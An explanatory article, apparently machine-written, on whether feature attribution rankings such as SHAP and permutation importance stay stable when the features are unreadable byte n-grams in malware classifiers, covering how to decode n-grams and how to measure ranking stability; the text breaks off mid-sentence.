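# Are feature attributions stable when people cannot read the features?

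## Attributions, n-grams and features people cannot read

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. A model takes in measured properties of an input, called features, and returns a prediction. An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to that prediction or to the model's behaviour overall. People mostly rank features by attribution, largest first, and use the ranking to decide whether to trust the model or to work out why it made a mistake.

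Both uses assume that the person looking at the ranking knows what the features are. That is a fair assumption for a loan model, whose features have names like income and age. But a malware classifier, which separates harmful files from harmless ones or sorts harmful files into families, may use thousands of short byte sequences as features. A ranking of these is a list of codes, so a reader cannot tell whether the top entry is sensible or guess whether it would still be on top if the developers retrained the model on the same data.

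### Turning a file into features

A computer file is a sequence of bytes. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, which programmers write as two hexadecimal digits, 00 to FF. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive units, such as bytes, characters, words or processor instructions. For example, "will fail" is a word 2-gram, and 008B4C240C89 is a byte 6-gram.

In *Interpreting Machine Learning Malware Detectors Which Leverage N-gram Analysis*, Briguglio and Saad (2020) made each byte 6-gram a feature with the value 1 if the file contains the sequence anywhere and 0 if it does not. Here are three of their sequences, with three imaginary files.

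| | 008B4C240C89 | 034C6F61644C | 00E404000000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| File 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| File 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The classifier gets only the row, which doesn't record where in the file the sequence occurred or how many times. Real rows are much longer than three columns; the simplest of Briguglio and Saad's models had 8,867.

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the high score of File 1. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as which columns matter most across the whole collection. The two can differ greatly, since a sequence that occurs in ten files out of ten thousand may determine the predictions for those ten but rank very low globally.

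### Three ways to score a feature

**The weight in a linear model.** A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant. In logistic regression, which converts that sum into a probability, raising a feature by 1 multiplies the predicted odds by e to the power of its weight. For a file with none of the 8,867 sequences, Briguglio and Saad's model gave a 1.4% probability of belonging to the malware family Kelihos_ver3. Adding the single sequence 00008B5DE43B, which has a weight of 4.39, raises the probability to 53%. Adding it multiplies the odds by the same factor for every file, so the weight is both a local and a global explanation. The weight does not measure how much the feature varies, so a sequence present in every file can have a large weight and still not help separate one file from another.

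**Permutation importance.** This works for any model, because it needs only the model's predictions. Take a set of labelled files, measure how well the model does, then shuffle one column so that each file gets some other file's value, and measure again. In scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of a widely used Python library, the importance of feature j is

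$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

where s is the original score and s with the subscripts k and j is the score after the k-th shuffle of column j. If a classifier gets 95% of files right, and three shuffles of one column bring that to 91%, 92% and 90%, the feature's importance is 4 percentage points. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, take a ratio of errors instead of a difference. On their scale 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the model's loss (its average penalty for wrong predictions), and 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature at all. Either way the result is a global explanation; it contains nothing about why File 1 in particular scored high.

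**The Shapley value.** Game theorists devised it to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. The features take the place of the partners, and the prediction is what they divide. Let N be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the model's average output when only the values of the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

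The term in brackets is the change in the output when feature i is added to a set of features that are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly that set comes before i. So the formula averages the change from adding i over every possible ordering of the features.

Two features are enough to see it work. Suppose a file contains sequences A and B, and a classifier returns these average scores for "malware":

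| What is known about the file | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| It contains A | 0.50 |
| It contains B | 0.40 |
| It contains both | 0.90 |

A and B can be added in two orders. A adds 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 if it comes first and 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. B adds 0.20 when first and 0.40 when second, which averages to 0.30. The two values sum to 0.70, the difference between the baseline of 0.20 and the file's score of 0.90. Separately, the two sequences would add only 0.50. The other 0.20 comes from their occurring together, and the formula divides it equally between them.

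*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies this formula to model predictions. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values meet three conditions together. The attributions must add up to the output, a feature that counts as missing must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays level whatever else is present. The result is often taken as a mark of quality, and rightly so, but it covers only how credit is divided within a given model. It does not guarantee that a second model trained on the same files would divide the credit the same way.

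With thousands of byte sequences as features, going through every subset is infeasible, so software approximates SHAP values, often by treating the features as independent, which overlapping n-grams are not. A sequence can also receive a nonzero attribution for being absent. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If a sequence has a weight of 2 and occurs in 30% of files, it gets +1.4 in a file that contains it and −0.6 in a file that lacks it. An analyst may therefore find a sequence high in the local ranking for a file that does not contain it.

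Analysts usually get a global feature ranking from SHAP by averaging the absolute SHAP values over many inputs. This ranking can differ from the one given by permutation importance, even for the same model. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar observes that each method defines importance differently, so a disagreement between two methods does not prove that either is wrong.

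### Who can read a feature

Kolonin and Arinicheva (2025), in *Interpretable recognition of cognitive distortions in natural language texts*, built a classifier for habits of thought that therapists treat as signs of a disorder. They list "will fail" among the most typical word n-grams for one such habit, catastrophizing. Anyone who knows English can see what this feature measures and has a fair idea why it might matter. A reader can tell neither from the byte n-gram 008B4C240C89, and Briguglio and Saad concede in their conclusion that it is hard to determine what a byte n-gram corresponds to without looking at a particular file for context.

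A feature is readable if a knowledgeable person can understand it from its name and value alone, without looking it up in an example. Readability depends largely on the choice of unit. For example, one of the five-character runs in the phrase "will fail" is "ill f", which is close to useless as a label. Byte windows have the same defect, since a six-byte window may begin and end in the middle of an instruction.

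Readability also depends on the reader. Someone who knows the standard codes for letters will spot "LoadL" inside 034C6F61644C, from the table above, and may suspect that it starts a longer name. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) define a readable feature as one that uses no codes except those its users readily understand, so "cm" is acceptable but "x12" is not. Their taxonomy, drawn from projects in five fields, separates properties that people tend to confuse. A feature is *understandable* if it refers to a real-world quantity that users can reason about, so log(humidity) may be readable without being understandable. It is *meaningful* if users have reason to believe it is related to the outcome. One child-welfare expert who worked with them had no trouble with a feature recording that both parents' dates of birth were missing, but could not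 see why it should lower a child's risk score.

Kolonin and Arinicheva found the same gap on a larger scale. They removed about 90% of the n-grams their method had learned for each category as clearly off-topic, including "the bus" and "left leg". They could do this because the n-grams were readable. A person can quickly strike "the bus" from a list of signs of distorted thinking, but nobody can do that with 00E404000000. The best reason to care about readability seems to be that it lets people notice bad features, though it does not make the features good.

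### Does it repeat, is it true of the model, does anyone understand it

People who ask whether they can trust a ranking of features may mean any of three things, and the literature does not always distinguish between them.

*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. The standard example is the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. One simple measure is the flip rate, which is how often two features change order in the ranking when developers retrain the model. Rankings can change even when nobody has made an error because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, a variable that is important to one accurate model may be unimportant to another. What "should not matter" is partly a judgement. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) left a model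 unchanged but replaced one person's exact age with one of twelve age ranges, and age fell from first to fifth in the SHAP ranking. People who think that replacement should not matter will call the result instability.

An explanation has *faithfulness* if it reports what the model uses. *FACE* (2025), on explanations of neural networks, defines faithfulness similarly and lists it separately from how easily people understand the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes a more practical test, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An attribution can pass this test even if people cannot read the feature. If a byte sequence has a high attribution, an observer who doesn't know what the bytes do can still predict that removing them will lower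 the score.

The remaining question is whether a reader understands what the feature stands for. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) also treats explicitness, faithfulness and stability as separate criteria. Its stability criterion requires one model to give similar explanations for similar inputs. A method could meet this criterion perfectly and still rank features differently after every retraining, and stability across retraining matters most here.

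Each of the three can fail while the other two hold, as some invented cases make clear.

A spam filter that uses word pairs as features can have attributions that are readable but unstable. For example, every copy of a certain scam might contain the sentence "your account stays locked until Friday", while "stays locked" and "locked until" occur in no other message. The two pairs would then be collinear features, meaning that they rise and fall together, so a model could use one in place of the other. The filter might rely on "stays locked" when trained with one seed and "locked until" when trained with another. Both explanations would be readable and correct for their own models, but they would rank the features differently. Treating the two pairs as a feature group would remove this problem. A feature group is a set of features that counts as one because its members overlap, occur together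 or stand for the same thing.

Next, suppose a bank explains its loan model with a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the original. The loan model bases its decisions on postcode. The surrogate has no access to postcodes, but income follows postcode closely in this city, so the surrogate imitates the decisions well using income. Income stays the top feature however often the bank retrains both models, and every customer knows what income is. The explanation is still unfaithful, because a refused customer who gets a rise but stays at the same address will be refused again.

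Last, a malware classifier ranks 008B4C240C89 first in each of twenty retrainings, and whenever an analyst removes the sequence from a file's row, the score drops by about as much as the attribution implied. The ranking is stable and faithful, but no one knows what the feature is. It might belong to a routine that steals passwords, or it might equally be an artefact, a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but is not the property the model was meant to detect. For example, the same compiler may have produced the harmful files in the collection. Further retraining on that collection cannot settle which it is, because an artefact would be in the data whatever the random seed.

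Unreadable features also make the other two failures harder to catch. A person who sees "stays locked" in one ranking and "locked until" in the next will suspect that little has changed. But byte n-grams that start a few bytes apart in the same stretch of code can look unrelated, so an analyst who sees one in each ranking may conclude that the model has learned something new.

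## Tracing an n-gram back to what it stands for

An analyst can find out what many byte sequences stand for. Some are fragments of text, like the "LoadL" in 034C6F61644C. Others are fragments of machine code, which a disassembler can help identify by translating the bytes back into processor instructions. Briguglio and Saad's study is good for practice because it lists the top features of three malware classifiers and leaves almost all of them in hexadecimal.

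### The study

Briguglio and Saad wanted to know whether existing explanation methods were useful to people who analyse malware. Their files came from a 2015 Microsoft competition. All are malicious, and each belongs to one of nine families. Microsoft supplied each file as hexadecimal text, along with information extracted by the disassembler IDA (Ronen, Radu and colleagues, 2018, *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge*). For safety, it removed the header, which tells Windows how to load the program. Briguglio and Saad report 10,896 files, but the family counts in their table add up to 10,868, as Microsoft's do.

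The candidate features were the roughly 2.5 billion distinct 6-grams in these files. Briguglio and Saad dropped any that occurred in fewer than 100 files, leaving 817,785. (The smallest family, Simda, has only 42 files, so this step removed every sequence that occurs in Simda alone.) They scored the rest by strength of association with the family labels, and kept 8,867 for a logistic regression and 9,980 for two other models, a random forest of 300 decision trees and a neural network with 40 hidden units. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the nine per-family accuracies, was 96.2% for the regression, 97.0% for the forest and 94.2% for the network, so the byte sequences evidently hold plenty of information about family.

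Briguglio and Saad could draw only limited conclusions about that information. Their regression consists of nine classifiers, one per family, and a sequence can count for one family and against another. They averaged the absolute weights to get a single ranking, which loses the direction of each effect and its exact size. They concede that this leaves only "vague statements" about which n-grams matter. They concluded from the forest's importance scores that the model does not depend on a handful of features, but found nothing else in the scores to help an analyst. For the network, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the layers and divides it among the units that contributed. The global result was again a list of codes. They learned more by examining one family or one file at a time, and they recommended that developers add human-readable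 features to the n-grams.

The paper puts the top fifteen features' share of the forest's total importance at 0.9%, but their printed scores add up to 0.121 out of a total of 1, or 12.1%. The figure of 0.9% fits the top feature alone, which scores 0.00901. If all 9,980 features were equally important, any fifteen would have 0.15% of the total, so the top fifteen have about eighty times an even share. The paper's conclusion still holds because the forest spreads most of its importance over thousands of other sequences.

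### What the top features spell

In ASCII, 41 to 5A are capital letters, 61 to 7A are lowercase letters, and 00 usually ends a piece of text. These codes are enough to read half of the forest's list. The rest looks like machine code for the x86 processors these programs run on, if one assumes a sensible starting point for each instruction. Neither reading is in the paper.

| Importance | 6-gram | Probable reading |
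|---|---|---|
| 0.90% | 060000E2EFB9 | Code: jump back and repeat a loop |
| 0.90% | 008A840D2F06 | Code: load one byte from memory |
| 0.90% | 7475616C416C | "tualAl" |
| 0.89% | 89F5034C2404 | Code: copy a value, then add another |
| 0.88% | 69727475616C | "irtual" |
| 0.87% | 8A040388840D | Code: load one byte, store one byte |
| 0.87% | 634164647265 | "cAddre" |
| 0.82% | 75616C416C6C | "ualAll" |
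| 0.78% | A10000000050 | Code: set up error handling |
| 0.74% | 727475616C41 | "rtualA" |
| 0.74% | 0064A1000000 | Code: set up error handling |
| 0.73% | 558BEC83EC08 | Code: standard opening of a function |
| 0.72% | 647265737300 | "dress", end of text |
| 0.70% | 7450726F6341 | "tProcA" |
| 0.69% | 726573730000 | "ress", end of text |

Eight of the fifteen n-grams appear within the names of two Windows functions, four in GetProcAddress and four in VirtualAlloc. A program calls VirtualAlloc to obtain memory and GetProcAddress to find another function by name while it is running. Together, the eight n-grams account for 6.3% of the forest's total importance.

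Some fragments can be identified more confidently than others. "tProcA" very likely comes from GetProcAddress. But "dress" could come from any text ending in "address", and "irtual" also fits VirtualFree, VirtualProtect and the error message "pure virtual function call", which many C++ programs contain.

Even a correct name does not explain why the feature matters. Korine and Hendler (2020), in *DAEMON*, trained a classifier on the same Microsoft files using sequences of 4 to 32 bytes. GetProcAddress and LoadLibraryA, which loads a library of functions, were among the best features for recognising one family, Ramnit. Korine and Hendler call both a sign of malice, because malware often uses them to load code that its header does not list. But GetProcAddress also has many innocent uses, as Raff, Fleming and colleagues (2019) point out in *KiloGrams*. The Microsoft collection also has no harmless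 files, so a classifier trained on it can learn to tell one family from another but not malware from ordinary software. Perhaps these names rank highly because some families leave them in plain text while others encrypt them, but confirming this would require looking at the files.

The network's list shares six sequences with the forest's: "irtual", "ualAll" and the four fragments of code that load, add, store and loop. Briguglio and Saad take this overlap as partial support for their way of ranking the network's inputs. Decoding the features enlarges the overlap slightly, since two more of the network's read "Alloc" and "lloc" at the end of a piece of text. Those could come from VirtualAlloc, but also from HeapAlloc or GlobalAlloc. The network's other seven features, including its top two, 0000000000FF and 000000000400, consist mostly of the bytes 00 and FF. Such sequences could come from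 padding, a small number or the edge of a picture, and a table of character codes doesn't show which.

Briguglio and Saad also list the network's top fifteen features for the family Kelihos_ver3 alone. Eleven of them contain the beginning of a capitalised name, such as "LoadL", "Dispa", "TlsGe", "Heap" or "IsWin", with at least one extra byte in front of it. The top feature is the byte 03 followed by "LoadL". A Windows program contains a list of the system functions it needs, and each name in the list is preceded by a two-byte number, called a hint, that gives its likely position in the library. The extra bytes are probably parts of hints. "LoadLibrary" occurs in so many programs that the name could hardly identify one family, but the hint depends on the tools that built the program. An analyst who translated 034C6F61644C only as "LoadLibrary" might therefore discard the byte that distinguishes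 the family.

For one Kelihos_ver3 file, the explanations from the forest and the network seem to trace back to the same part of the file. Briguglio and Saad picked the tree in the forest that gave the correct family the highest probability, and found that the 6-gram 002500000031 and the tree's constant term together accounted for 97.3% of its prediction. They then listed the ten most relevant inputs to the network's most important hidden unit for that file. Eight of the ten have the same form as the tree's 6-gram: a small number, three zero bytes, another small number. Programs commonly store a whole number in four bytes with the smallest part first, so 25 00 00 00 31 would be 37 followed by the first byte of 49. All nine sequences could come from one table of numbers. They suggest finding the code that corresponds to 002500000031 and comparing it with what experts know about the family.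 If the sequence is data, no such code exists, and an analyst would have to find the code that reads the table.

### Looking a sequence up

Someone has to open the files to check guesses like these. In an appendix, Briguglio and Saad describe an automatic lookup that covers the first three steps below.

1. **Find the bytes.** Take a file in which the feature has the value 1 and search for the sequence. In Microsoft's files the bytes are text, printed in lines of sixteen, so join the lines first and ignore matches that start halfway through a byte.
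2. **Get the address.** Work out from the position of the match where the sequence would sit in the program's memory.
3. **Open the disassembly** and go to that address.
4. **Read the surroundings.** Decide whether the bytes are code, text or other data. If they are code, read the function around them.
5. **Repeat** for every other match in the file, then for many more files.
6. **Count the distinct contexts**, treating matches as the same if they show the same name or do the same thing.

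*High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) reports that many files in the Microsoft collection contain "??" where bytes should be, and that some contain nothing else. Its pipeline deletes these marks before turning the files into images. Deleting them before searching for an n-gram would create false matches, because it joins bytes that were not adjacent in the original file.

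Briguglio and Saad demonstrate the lookup on the 6-gram D0506A00E8B8, in the same Kelihos_ver3 file as before. The search leads to these four instructions, with the matching bytes in bold:

| Address | Bytes | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0063598A | 13 **D0** | adc edx, eax |
| 0063598C | **50** | push eax |
| 0063598D | **6A 00** | push 0 |
| 0063598F | **E8 B8** FD FF FF | call loc_63574C |

The program adds one register (a small store inside the processor) to another, puts two values on the stack and calls a function. These operations are routine and show no sign of malice. The 6-gram isn't in any of the paper's lists of top features, so the example shows that a lookup works but doesn't explain any of the models.

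Both ends of the sequence fall in the middle of an instruction. At the start, D0 identifies the two registers, but the operation is in the byte before it, which the feature leaves out. If that byte were 03, the processor would do a plain addition; if it were 8B, it would copy a value; and if it were FF, it would call a function whose address is in eax. At the end, B8 is the first of four bytes that give the distance to the called function, here 584 bytes backwards. If the malware's author inserted one more instruction between the function and the call, the distance would change and the feature would probably go from 1 to 0, though the program would still push the same values and call the same function.

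A lookup like this gives a local meaning, the meaning of the sequence in that file. A global ranking needs more, because the model learned its weight for D0506A00E8B8 from every training file that contains the sequence, including any in which the missing first byte is FF. Suppose a sequence has a second meaning in a fraction p of the files that contain it. The chance of missing that meaning in m random lookups is

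$$(1-p)^m$$

If p is 10%, one lookup has a 90% chance of missing the second meaning, and thirty lookups have about a 4% chance of missing it. Random sampling can still mislead when the families differ in size. Kelihos_ver3 has seventy times as many files as Simda, so a random sample of files containing a sequence might include none from Simda, even if the sequence matters mainly for that family. It is better to draw some files from each family in which the sequence occurs.

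If every match is part of GetProcAddress, the analyst can write that name beside the feature. If the matches appear in dozens of unrelated contexts, as they probably would for 0000000000FF, the analyst should note that the feature has no single meaning.

It also helps to record where each feature is useful while building the model. Korine and Hendler's software tags each sequence with the pairs of families that it separates well. They could therefore report that C9C35651538D9920 and C71083C11039D175C9 together identify Ramnit perfectly, without knowing what either one is. They take the two for encrypted or packed (compressed) material, and say that missing headers make many sequences from such material hard to decipher. However, both are probably ordinary code. Read as x86 instructions, the first is the end of one function and the beginning of the next, and the second moves through memory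 sixteen bytes at a time and jumps back to repeat. Random bytes would rarely form such coherent instructions. A few lookups would show what the loop does.

Tracing n-grams back to what they stand for takes time. *Towards interpreting ML-based automated malware detection models* (2021), a survey, notes that more elaborate manual analysis of n-gram features gives a more detailed interpretation. Software can do the searching, and Briguglio's master's thesis, *Machine Learning Interpretability in Malware Detection* (2020), includes output from tracing relevant 6-grams back to snippets of code, but a person still has to read the snippets. Briguglio and Saad warn that highlighting the sequences that mattered in each tree of the forest could give an analyst hundreds of snippets for a single file.

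### Making the n-gram longer

Another way to make a feature legible is to use a longer n-gram. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) attributes researchers' interest in longer n-grams to the limited meaning of six or so bytes. A single x86 instruction can be up to fifteen bytes long. For a long time, longer n-grams required too much computation, because the usual software kept a count for every distinct sequence, and long sequences are mostly distinct.

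Raff and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 with an algorithm called KiloGrams, which goes through the files twice. The first pass assigns each n-gram to one of about two billion numbered buckets and counts only how many land in each bucket. The second pass individually counts the n-grams that fall into the fullest buckets. This works because a few n-grams are very common and nearly all the others are rare. The running time does not grow with n, so they could try sequences of 1,024 bytes and more. A common stretch of ℓ bytes contains ℓ − n + 1 overlapping n-grams, which would crowd out other n-grams, so they also discarded most n-grams by a fixed rule based on the bucket number.

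The long features were much easier to interpret. Experienced and junior analysts usually needed a few minutes to work out what one meant, though some took longer. Several 64-byte sequences contained parts of Windows settings. One of these settings, which makes a program start whenever the user logs in, occurred in 12% of the malware in one collection. Another 64-byte sequence was part of an icon that several malicious files shared. An analyst identified a 512-byte sequence from a PDF as part of a disguised script for attacking PDF readers, but only after finding the full script on the web and untangling it by hand.

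One of the 64-byte sequences is code that builds the name "VirtualAlloc" in memory from three parts, "Virt", "ualA" and "lloc", to hide what the program is about to do. In the file, six bytes of instructions separate each part from the next, so none of the forest's four fragments of VirtualAlloc would match there. "irtual" and the other three fragments indicate whether the name occurs in one piece, and a program can use the function while all four features are 0. A 64-byte sequence is long enough to show how the code assembles the name.

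The price is accuracy. Raff and colleagues trained linear models on four collections and tested n-grams from 8 bytes upwards. These are some of the balanced accuracies, in per cent:

| n | Windows programs, 2014–15 | Windows programs, 2017 | PDF files | 20 malware families | Trained on 2014–15, tested on 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
| 16 | 96.7 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 92.3 | 95.9 |
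| 64 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 92.0 | 87.4 | 92.9 |
| 256 | 92.6 | 90.3 | 91.3 | 76.5 | 86.6 |
| 1,024 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 72.3 | 67.1 | 72.6 |

Eight-byte sequences did best everywhere. Performance drops steeply with longer sequences when sorting malware into families, the task closest to Briguglio and Saad's. Long sequences also hold up poorly over time, as the last column shows. Raff and colleagues think this is because a longer sequence picks out a smaller and more specific group of files. When they turned 256-byte sequences into a detection rule, it raised no false alarms in the test files but caught only 5% of the malware. A ranking of such features would be easy to read, but most predictions would have to depend on something else.

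Short byte sequences are still used in practice. *Zipf-Gramming* (Raff, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) describes a byte n-gram detector that the US federal government has used for several years, and reports that sequences of 6 to 8 bytes still give the best accuracy. The detector has to fit in 2 megabytes and return an answer within 10 milliseconds, and even simple disassembly is too slow for the volume of files. It selects the few files that deserve a closer look by slower software or a human analyst. An analyst who gets one of those files can at least find in it the sequences that triggered the detector.

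## Measuring whether a ranking is stable

Decoding fifteen n-grams can take an analyst hours, and much of that work is wasted if the next training run ranks fifteen others at the top. Checking for this means changing something, producing the ranking again and comparing the two, which takes mostly computer time. The result depends on what is changed. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) define stability as robustness both to the sampling of the data and to the algorithm's own randomness. Testing for both takes two experiments, and a ranking that comes from explaining a trained model may need five.

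### What to vary

| What changes | What stays the same | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random samples | The model and the files it explains | Anyone who reads the explanation |
| The training seed | Training files, explained files, settings | Developers who compare one version of a model with the next |
| The training files | Seed, explained files, settings | Analysts who want to learn about a malware family |
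| The type of model | Training files and explained files | The same analysts, before they treat a feature as a fact about malware |
| The input, slightly | The model and the explainer | Anyone who expects similar files to get similar explanations |

If the question is why the detector now in use flagged a particular file, only the explainer's noise matters. Retraining is irrelevant because it produces a different model from the one being explained. But anyone who reports that Kelihos_ver3 is recognisable by certain sequences is making a claim about the family, and that claim should still hold with a new seed, a new sample of files and preferably a different kind of model.

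The first check is on the explainer, because its noise affects all the other comparisons. SHAP software usually fills in the "unknown" features with values from a background sample of other inputs, so a new background sample can change the ranking for the same prediction by the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that confidently refuses someone a loan. In one run the top three features are the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another they are savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

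Their protocol uses one seed for training and another for the explainer's background sample, and changes one while holding the other fixed. On two small datasets, with 392 and 988 people, retraining usually changed the explanations more. On two datasets of about 45,000, changing the explainer's seed changed them more, though some of that effect may not come from the background sample, because the seed did not control every random step inside the SHAP software. Retraining can also have a much larger effect than the background sample. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, explained one neural network 20 times on a standard breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They counted a pair as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. With 50 background rows, 11% of pairs were unstable, and with 200 rows, 4% were. When they instead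 retrained the network 20 times, 87% were unstable.

More sampling reduces explainer noise, and statistical tests can help decide when to stop. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) uses the standard error of each attribution. One of its procedures works down the list from the top until it reaches a feature that is not clearly above everything below it. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the order up to that point matches the order that unlimited sampling would give for the same model. This guarantee does not extend to other models.

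Fixing the explainer's seed or using a small, tidy background makes the output repeatable but doesn't make it correct. Hwang, Lee and colleagues replaced the random background with a few cluster averages, and repeated runs agreed much better. But for a decision tree on one credit dataset, 89% of the resulting explanations had top three features that differed markedly from those obtained with the full training data, compared with 6% for random backgrounds.

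To measure the effect of the **training seed**, researchers can retrain the model on the same files with another seed, then explain the same test files with the same explainer settings. It is easy to change the test files by mistake. Caraker and colleagues at first drew a new split of the data for each seed, and found 37% of pairs unstable across 50 models. With one fixed split, 23% of pairs were unstable. They attribute the difference to the changing test set, but a new split also changes the training rows.

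The opposite mistake is to vary a seed that has no effect on the model. Their models came from XGBoost, a popular program that trains decision trees one after another. Without random sampling of rows or columns, XGBoost returns the same model for every seed, and twenty identical rankings would look like perfect stability. Most logistic regressions also give the same model for every seed, because they have a single best set of weights.

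One way to test whether a ranking depends on the training files is to hold the seed fixed and train on different random samples, say 80% of the files each time. When Caraker and colleagues did this, 45 pairs were unstable, against 67 when only XGBoost's internal randomness varied. Briguglio and Saad chose their byte n-grams by association with the family labels, so in a test like theirs the selection has to be repeated on every sample. Reusing the n-grams chosen on the full collection would partly determine the result in advance.

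Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested how much LIME's explanations change when the input is reworded. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model to the classifier's output on altered copies of the input. They first measured how much the explanations vary when the text stays the same. Changing only the number of altered copies made explanations 16% to 28.5% less similar to the default one, on average, across three collections of text, so only a larger change counts as evidence that LIME is sensitive to the input. In one description of a patient's symptoms, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third place to eleventh, though the predicted disease stayed the same.

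This test is harder to interpret with n-grams, because adding an instruction can change the model's input row without changing the program's behaviour. The correct explanation may then be different too.

### Overlap, correlation and flips

**Top-k Jaccard overlap** compares only the first k features of each list. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

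Two top-5 lists that share three features contain seven different features between them, so J = 3/7, or 0.43, even though 60% of each list is shared. Sharing four features gives 0.67 and sharing one gives 0.11.

Some overlap happens by luck. Two random sets of k features out of p share k²/p on average, as Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), points out. She therefore subtracts the expected overlap from both the observed number of shared features, r, and the maximum possible:

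$$I = \frac{r - k^2/p}{k - k^2/p}$$

Identical lists score 1 and random ones score about 0. If two lists of five share three features, they score 0.20 when there are only 10 features to choose from, because 2.5 would be shared by chance. With 8,867 features, as in Briguglio and Saad's regression, the expected chance overlap is 0.003 features and the same lists score 0.60. Almost any overlap between n-gram lists therefore beats chance, so beating chance is weak evidence that a ranking is stable.

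The forest and the network share six of their top fifteen sequences, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. This gives a Jaccard overlap of 6/24, or 0.25. The true agreement is probably higher, since the measure counts "irtual" and "rtualA" as unrelated. Counting them as one feature requires grouping, which comes later.

**Spearman rank correlation** uses the whole ranking. If d is the difference between a feature's two ranks, then

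$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{p(p^2-1)}$$

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2017) gives an example with five features and three rankings. The first ranking is 5, 3, 1, 4, 2 and the second is 4, 3, 1, 5, 2. Two features differ by one place each, so the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. The third ranking, 5, 3, 2, 4, 1, has a correlation of 0.90 with the first and 0.80 with the second. The stability of the method is the average over all pairs, 0.87. This is an estimate, and another three training samples would give a somewhat different figure.

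**The flip rate** measures how inconsistently two features are ordered across trainings. Suppose sequence A ranks above sequence B in 14 of 20 trainings and below it in 6. The flip rate can mean the minority share, 6/20 = 30%, or the chance that two randomly chosen trainings disagree, which is (14 × 6)/190 = 44% because there are 190 pairs of trainings. Both reach their maximum, about one half, when each sequence ranks higher in half of the trainings. Caraker and colleagues use the minority share in a survey of 77 datasets, but some of their other tables have maxima of 0.51, which is too high for a minority share. A quoted flip rate is therefore ambiguous unless its definition is given.

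Flip rates can differ widely within one ranking. In the breast-cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei swapped ranks 48% of the time, while another closely correlated pair swapped 2% of the time. The next section explains why.

Counting flips takes many trainings. If a pair never changes order in five trainings, the minority share could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence), and after twenty trainings without a change it could be 14%. Caraker and colleagues offer a quicker test that also uses the size of the gap between the two attributions. With M models, it is

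$$Z = \frac{|\text{mean gap}|}{\text{standard deviation of the gap}/\sqrt{M}}$$

Suppose the gaps in five models are 0.03, 0.01, −0.01, 0.02 and 0. The mean is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.016 and Z is 1.4. That is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the order is unsettled.

They treat a pair with Z above 1.96 as stable, which seems wrong. Z grows with the number of models, so with enough of them even a tiny average gap will pass. By their own formula, a pair that just reaches 1.96 has a minority share of about 19% with five models and 35% with twenty-five. The test can establish which feature is ahead on average, but the next training run may still reverse their order. To judge how likely that is, it is better to divide the mean gap by the standard deviation alone, without the √M. Among 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, this ratio exceeded 1.96 for 228, all of which had flip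 rates below 5%.

Hwang and colleagues and Burger and colleagues both use another measure, rank-biased overlap, which compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, with the most weight on the earliest comparisons. Comparing the attributions themselves is less useful, because small changes in scores are enough to reorder features whose scores are nearly equal. On one of the large credit datasets, the distance between two runs' attributions almost never exceeded the reference level that Hwang and colleagues had set, yet the top three changed by more than its own reference level in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method.

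### Why a high correlation can mean little

Take a ranking of 47 features, and suppose that retraining swaps the first five with the next five. Nothing in the old top five remains, so the Jaccard overlap is 0. But only ten features have moved, by five places each, and the correlation is

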